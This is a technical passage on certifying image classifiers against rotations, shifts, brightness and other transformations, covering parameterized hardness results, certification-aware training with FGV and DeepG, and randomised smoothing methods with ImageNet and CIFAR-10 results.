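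Rotations do not fit this setting, and neither do simultaneous horizontal and vertical shifts, because the pixel values are then curved functions of κ. A program can approximate the curved path of rotated images with many short straight segments, but it must allow for a small error in each pixel before a proof for the segments also holds for the rotated images. For an MNIST image, these errors add 784 independent inputs to the single angle, so every pixel again varies in the exact problem. If the angle range is split into narrow intervals, the errors are small and an incomplete verifier can often bound their effect, but the method is then no longer complete.

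### Whether the exponent must grow with d

For a fixed number of layers and parameters, listing the pieces takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. A much better algorithm would take time f(d) · n^c, where f can grow quickly but c is the same for every d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT. For n = 10,000 and d = 4, for example, an algorithm that takes 2^d · n² steps would need 1.6 billion, while one that takes n^d steps would need 10¹⁶.

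Froese, Grillo and Skutella found such an improvement for deciding injectivity, that is, whether a ReLU layer always gives different outputs for different inputs. An earlier method had to search up to n^d pieces. Their method looks for a region where too few neurons are active to tell all inputs apart. By Helly's theorem, it has to try at most d + 1 neurons at each step, so the search has at most about (d + 1)^d branches. For d = 4 that is 625, regardless of the number of neurons in the layer.

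Verification almost certainly has no such shortcut. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves this under a standard assumption about cliques. A clique is a set of k vertices in a graph, all joined to one another (this k is unrelated to the number of cuts per parameter). Trying every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about n^k steps. Nobody has found an algorithm in which the exponent of n stays constant as k grows, and the assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that none exists. W[1] is the class of problems that convert efficiently into the clique problem.

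The proof converts a graph into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, whose output is positive for some input only if the graph contains the clique. The number of inputs, d, grows only in proportion to k. A fixed-parameter tractable verifier would therefore find cliques just as efficiently, contradicting the assumption. The proof thus shows that the problem is W[1]-hard in d.

With ℓ layers the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard. The classes W[2], W[3] and so on each contain the one before and are probably larger, so an algorithm that is fast when few parameters vary would be even more surprising for deeper networks. Froese and colleagues proved the same hardness for approximating the network's maximum to within any constant factor. It also holds for computing the Lipschitz constant and, with three or more layers, for approximating it. A tight bound on how fast the margin changes would help to combine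 separate certificates, but these results make it hard to compute even when only a few parameters vary.

Depth makes the problem hard even with a single parameter. The function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Each further application of the function doubles the number of linear pieces, so thirty hidden layers of two neurons each can produce more than a billion pieces. Froese and colleagues proved that with one input and no limit on depth, it is NP-hard to decide whether the network's output is ever positive.

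This result applies to brightness changes too. Adding β to every pixel changes the input of each first-layer neuron by β times the sum of its weights. With the right weights and biases, the image classifier can behave like any one-input network as β varies. Exact certification against brightness alone is therefore NP-hard if the depth is unlimited. As with the 3-SAT networks, the proof relies on specially built examples, and a trained network may have far fewer pieces.

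### The lower bound that lost its support

The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] rules out a constant exponent but not one that grows more slowly than d. For example, an algorithm taking n^√d steps would need 10⁸ instead of 10¹⁶ for n = 10,000 and d = 4. To exclude such algorithms, Froese and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that solving 3-SAT with N variables takes at least 2^(cN) steps for some constant c > 0. ETH implies that the exponent for finding a clique must grow in proportion to k. By the conversion from graphs to networks, the exponent for verification must then grow in proportion to d, a lower bound written as n^Ω(d). Froese and colleagues concluded that listing the pieces is "essentially optimal".

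ETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, less than two months after the latest version of their paper, OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

steps, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than N, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis.

This does not make any verifier faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This figure does not apply to the simpler refutations that followed, including one described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). But even a practical algorithm for 3-SAT might not help, because a formula that describes a network needs variables for the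 individual bits of its arithmetic. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the same reason why the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose translation into 3-SAT has too many variables.

The lower bound n^Ω(d) therefore no longer has a proof, but nobody has shown it to be false. Computational Complexity points out that a false hypothesis can still have true consequences. Current theory no longer rules out an exact verifier with a much smaller exponent.

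The NP-hardness results never depended on ETH. The W-hardness results also remain valid, and they still rule out a constant exponent if FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH removes one reason to believe this assumption but doesn't disprove it. The new algorithms do come close to disproving it, however. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes a class called M[1], which lies inside W[1] and equals FPT if a certain version of ETH fails. The new algorithms refute that version too, so M[1] equals FPT, while W[1] may still be larger. Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the field's standard assumption and uses it to recover many lower bounds that used to depend on ETH.

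*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This hypothesis states that, for any fixed c below 1, no algorithm solves every logical formula of length L in 2^(L^c) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict it. Soltanalian's construction turns a formula into a network of proportional size, so under this hypothesis exact verification still takes nearly exponential time when every input can vary.

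For a small number of parameters, Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis is more useful. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a k × k grid. Trying all the choices takes k^k steps, or 2^(k log k), and the hypothesis states that no algorithm can reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor. According to Molter, this would again imply that the exponent for finding cliques grows in proportion to k. The conversion by Froese and colleagues would then restore the bound n^Ω(d) for verification. A faster clique algorithm appeared in November 2026, but Brunner and colleagues note that on these grids it improves only the constant in the exponent. The hypothesis is therefore still open, but it dates only from the end of October 2026, so researchers have had little time to try to disprove it.

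## Training for certifiability, and certificates by random sampling

The hardness results concern networks built to be difficult to certify, and a developer can train one that is easier to certify. A developer can also certify a different classifier, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the image, or accept a bound based on measured slopes instead of proven ones.

### The certifier inside the training loop

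The same certifier can give very different results on networks trained differently. Balunović and colleagues ran DeepG on MNIST networks for shifts of up to two pixels. It certified 12.0% of the images with standard training and 77.0% when they trained the network on randomly shifted images with worst-case pixel noise.

That training does not use the certifier. Yang and colleagues go further and make FGV's interval bounds part of what the network learns from. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that is small when the true class has clearly the highest score. Ideally, the loss would include every split of the parameter box, but rotations on CIFAR-10 need 100,000 splits. For each batch of images, the program therefore draws one random value of κ, places a small box around it, and computes

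loss = ω · ℓ(scores at κ) + (1 − ω) · ℓ(worst-case scores over the small box).

FGV supplies the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for the others. The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, while the box grows from zero to its final width. Since κ changes with every batch, the small boxes gradually cover the whole range.

The second term is large when the output intervals are wide, so training discourages large positive and negative weights whose effects cancel for real images but not in interval arithmetic. The resulting network's margins stay positive even when the bounds are loose.

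Widening the small box used in training lowers ordinary accuracy but, up to a point, raises certified accuracy. For rotation with shearing on CIFAR-10, boxes as wide as the splits used for certification gave 73.5% ordinary accuracy and 45.6% certified accuracy. Doubling that width gave 70.1% and 51.0%, and tripling it gave 66.6% and 50.8%.

Training also works better when the intervals follow the transformation. Yang and colleagues trained another network with the same interval arithmetic but with an ℓ∞ ball around each rotated image. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, it reached 62.2% ordinary and 46.4% certified accuracy, compared with 80.5% and 63.2% for the network trained on geometric intervals. The ball widens every pixel's interval equally, even though a small rotation barely changes most pixels. Training on geometric intervals took 6.1 seconds per pass through the data, a second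 more than training on rotated images alone, but used about three times as much memory.

### Combined transformations on FGV-trained networks

The next table gives results for the full test sets of 10,000 images. The number of splits is calculated from the ranges and split widths that Yang and colleagues list. The last column gives DeepG's certified accuracy on 100 images, for networks trained with pixel noise and transformed images.

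| Test | d | Splits | Accuracy | Certified by FGV | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 1 | 240 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 86% |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 2 | 6,400 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 77% |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 4 | 3,200 | 99.1% | 92.6% | 34% |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 5 | 16,384 | 99.1% | 96.3% | 72% |
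| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 1 | 100,000 | 80.5% | 63.2% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 2 | 64,000 | 70.1% | 51.0% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 4 | 640,000 | 71.3% | 42.3% | 43% |
| TinyImageNet, rotation 5° | 1 | 10,000 | 26.0% | 13.1% | – |

On MNIST, the share of images with a joint certificate rises most for the combination of four transformations, from 34% to 92.6%.

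Training makes each split quick to check, but the number of splits still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the last CIFAR-10 test, FGV divides the rotation and scaling ranges into 400 pieces each and the contrast range into four, and leaves the brightness range whole. Checking one split for one image takes only about four millionths of a second, so all 640,000 splits take 2.7 seconds. If shifts in two directions also needed 400 pieces each, the proof would take about five days per image.

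Yang and colleagues concluded that training a network for certification and checking it with a fast, loose certifier works better than applying precise bounds to a network without such training. Their comparison with DeepG supports this, but Super-DeepG's later results on larger images weaken the case. On TinyImageNet, the largest FGV-trained network was certified on 17.4% of images for rotation, 21.3% for scaling and 25.7% for shearing, with ordinary accuracy between 32% and 36%. Over the same ranges, Super-DeepG certified at least as many images for each transformation, and nearly twice as many for shearing, on a network with 59% accuracy and no geometric training. The comparison is rough because the networks and test images differ, but the FGV-trained network was much less accurate and was not certified on more images.

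Training for certifiability does not always reduce accuracy. On the steering task, the average error was 5.36° with FGV training and 6.07° with regular training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the interval bounds reduced overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off neurons during training, reduced the error further, to 4.85°, but barely narrowed the certified range.

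### A vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing replaces the network h with a smoothed classifier g. To label an image, g makes many randomly altered copies of it, runs h on each, and returns the most common label. This vote can come with a guarantee, and the case of a transformation with a single parameter is enough to show why.

Suppose g adds a random amount ε to the brightness of every pixel, where ε has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that h returns the true class t. If the image has already been brightened by β, the total change is β + ε, which has a normal distribution with mean β and the same standard deviation σ.

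The probability of t may now be lower. Nothing is known about h except that it is right on a set of brightness changes with total probability p. For a positive β, the move does most damage if h is right exactly when the change is below some cutoff c, because those changes lose the most probability. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the cutoff satisfies Φ(c/σ) = p. After the move, the probability of t is therefore at least

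Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − β/σ).

This stays above one half, so t still wins the vote, as long as

|β| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.4, a vote share of 84% certifies every brightness change up to 0.4 in either direction, and 97.7% certifies changes up to 0.8. The argument does not depend on the architecture of h, so certification doesn't require relaxing ReLUs or computing pixel bounds, and a larger network only makes each forward pass slower.

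The certifier cannot compute p exactly, so it counts the votes in a sample and uses a lower confidence limit, usually with a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample receive the right label, the limit is only 99.3%, which certifies changes up to 2.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit is 99.993%, which certifies changes up to 3.8σ. Taking a hundred times as many samples extends the largest certifiable range by about half.

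The guarantee is weaker than FGV's in two respects. A certificate has a small chance of being false, which Yang and colleagues consider a possible problem in safety-critical uses. The certificate also applies to g, so the deployed system has to take the vote too, which they say can require up to 10,000 runs of the network per image.

### Transformations that combine into themselves

The derivation relied on the fact that changing brightness by β and then by ε is the same as changing it once by β + ε. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is always the same as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared radii of the two blurs add. Shifts by whole pixels are resolvable with reflection padding but not with black padding, which erases whatever leaves the frame.

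Brightness changes are resolvable only if the software does not clip pixel values, because a second change cannot restore what clipping removed. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping.

Resolvable transformations are also easy to combine. Suppose d parameters simply add up, and the smoothed classifier varies all of them at random, with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_d. If each parameter is measured in units of its own σ, only the length of the combined change matters, and the condition becomes

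√((κ₁/σ₁)² + … + (κ_d/σ_d)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

The left side is largest at the corners of the box, and all corners give the same value, so one check covers every combination. But more parameters require a higher vote share. If each parameter can change by up to its own σ, the required share is 84% for one parameter, 92% for two, 96% for three and 98% for four. With 20 pieces per parameter, the number of splits would rise from 20 for one parameter to 160,000 for four.

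Contrast needs a correction because it rescales any brightness change that follows it. With this correction, Li and colleagues need to check only two points for the whole box. They also proved that blur, shifts, brightness and contrast remain resolvable when combined, and certified all four jointly on ImageNet.

### Rotation and scaling need a second bound

Rotating an image twice interpolates twice, so rotation is not resolvable, and voting over random angles does not give the guarantee above. Li and colleagues instead add independent random noise to every pixel. By the same reasoning as before, g then gives one label to every image within an ℓ₂ distance of

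R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

from the image it voted on. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 90%, R is 0.64.

Their method then works in three steps:

1. It rotates the image to N evenly spaced angles and takes a separate vote at each.
2. It computes a limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of these N images.
3. It certifies the whole range if every vote returns t and M is smaller than every R.

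The method uses many small balls that overlap along the curve of rotated images, instead of one large ball. To find M, the program measures distances at further angles between the N samples and uses a Lipschitz constant to account for the angles it does not measure. This constant is proven, and the calculation does not involve the network, so the result can be reused for any classifier. For rotations on CIFAR-10, the calculation took less than two seconds per image with 556 angles and 200 finer steps between neighbours. The method also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, because pixels that enter from the padding could otherwise jump in value.

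The votes take much longer, because 556 angles with up to 10,000 noisy copies each can require 5.6 million forward passes. The program usually needs far fewer because it stops sampling at an angle once R is certain to exceed M, and abandons the image at the first angle that fails.

Resolution still matters. In a smooth scene, a given rotation changes each pixel's value by about the same amount at any resolution, but the ℓ₂ distance adds up over m² pixels and so grows in proportion to m. With the same noise, going from 28 to 224 pixels requires eight times as many angles, and sharp edges require more. Stronger noise can compensate by increasing R, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. For rotations of up to 30° on ImageNet, Li and colleagues tried three noise levels:

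| Noise σ | Accuracy on unrotated images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% |

An ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy on the same 500 images.

### Results on ImageNet

These experiments, published in 2021, used 224×224 images. The next table gives certified accuracy, and the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and an ordinary network under the strongest attack. Each vote used 100,000 copies for the resolvable transformations, and up to 10,000 copies at each sampled angle or scaling factor for the others.

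| Transformation | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Ordinary, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast 40%, brightness 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, shifts of 10 pixels, contrast 20%, brightness 20% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |
| Rotation 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation 30°, brightness 20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
| Scaling 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
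| Scaling 30%, brightness 30% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

For rotation alone, smoothing made a proof possible but did not make the classifier noticeably more robust to the attack. For scaling alone, the smoothed classifier did worse than the ordinary network because the noise had already reduced its accuracy so much. Li and colleagues acknowledge both results. Smoothing helped much more against the combinations.

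Adding brightness to rotation cost only 3.6 percentage points of certified accuracy. The classifier varies the brightness at random as well as adding pixel noise, and for brightness changes of up to b the condition becomes

R > √(M² + (σb/σ_b)²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the random brightness change. The number of angles does not increase. Certifying rotation with brightness took about 41 minutes per ImageNet image on one GPU.

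Rotation with scaling is different because neither is resolvable, so the method would have to sample a grid of angles and scaling factors. Using 556 values of each would require about 309,000 images and up to 3 billion forward passes. The number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of such parameters. Li and colleagues did not test this combination. They note that combining many transformations would require far more samples, and argue that combinations of more than two produce unrealistic images. Whether the images are unrealistic depends on the ranges of the transformations, since Arif and colleagues found damaging combinations of up to four changes that still resembled the original images.

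### Learned transformations and numerical bounds

Some transformations, such as zoom blur and pixelation, have no convenient formula from which to derive a bound. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation. It encodes the parameters and the image separately, adds the two codes, and turns the sum into a transformed image:

x(κ) ≈ H(F₁(κ) + F₂(x)).

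The addition makes part of the imitation resolvable. Random noise in the parameters handles that part, and noise in the added codes handles the rest. The certified range shrinks as the imitation departs from a resolvable transformation, and it shrinks further in proportion to the largest difference between the imitation and the real transformation.

On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 45.3% against pixelation, which earlier methods could not certify. For rotations of up to 10°, they certified 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for the method of Li and colleagues, which uses the actual formula for rotation. The theorem of Hao and colleagues allows several parameters, but they tested only one combination, brightness with contrast, and did not use ImageNet. Their guarantee also depends on the largest departure from a resolvable transformation, which they search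 for numerically. If the search missed the maximum, the certified range would be too wide.

General Lipschitz, Korzh and colleagues' method, covers any combination of resolvable transformations without a separate derivation for each. A program samples random parameters to estimate how fast the vote share can fall, and reuses the resulting curves for every image. The usual 0.1% error probability applies to the vote count and excludes the error in these curves, which Korzh and colleagues analyse separately.

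They tested 500 ImageNet images with 1,000 random copies of each. They certified 62% of the images for contrast and brightness changes of up to 40%, and 46% for brightness changes of up to 20% with shifts of up to 56 pixels. But they certified only 9% for contrast changes of up to 20% with shifts of up to 25 pixels, and 6% when they added brightness changes and reduced the shifts to 15 pixels. In such cases the copies vary so much that the true class often gets less than half the votes, and the method then cannot certify the image, even though a single check would cover the whole box.

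### Searching with measured slopes

Wang and colleagues' search tool, GeoRobust, works on the original classifier, without special training or voting. It needs only the network's outputs, so the number of runs does not depend directly on the number of neurons. It can also handle combinations of rotation, scaling and shifts, which are difficult for smoothing.

GeoRobust does not prove a lower bound on the margin between the points it tests. Suppose a simpler search tests nine evenly spaced parameter values from −1 to 1 and finds margins between 0.5 and 0.6. Neighbouring points are 0.25 apart, so the steepest slope it can have measured between them is 0.4. If that were a true Lipschitz constant, the margin could not fall below 0.45 anywhere in the range. But the margin could drop from 0.5 to −0.5 and recover within an interval 0.1 wide between two test points, with a slope of 20, and the search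 would miss it. GeoRobust chooses its points more cleverly but can miss such a drop too. Cohen and colleagues class some methods of this kind as unsound.

Smoothing provides the missing limit. In the brightness example, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of β for any network. The rotation method of Li and colleagues in effect searches over angles using such a proven limit, but it may need 10,000 forward passes to evaluate a point, whereas GeoRobust needs one.
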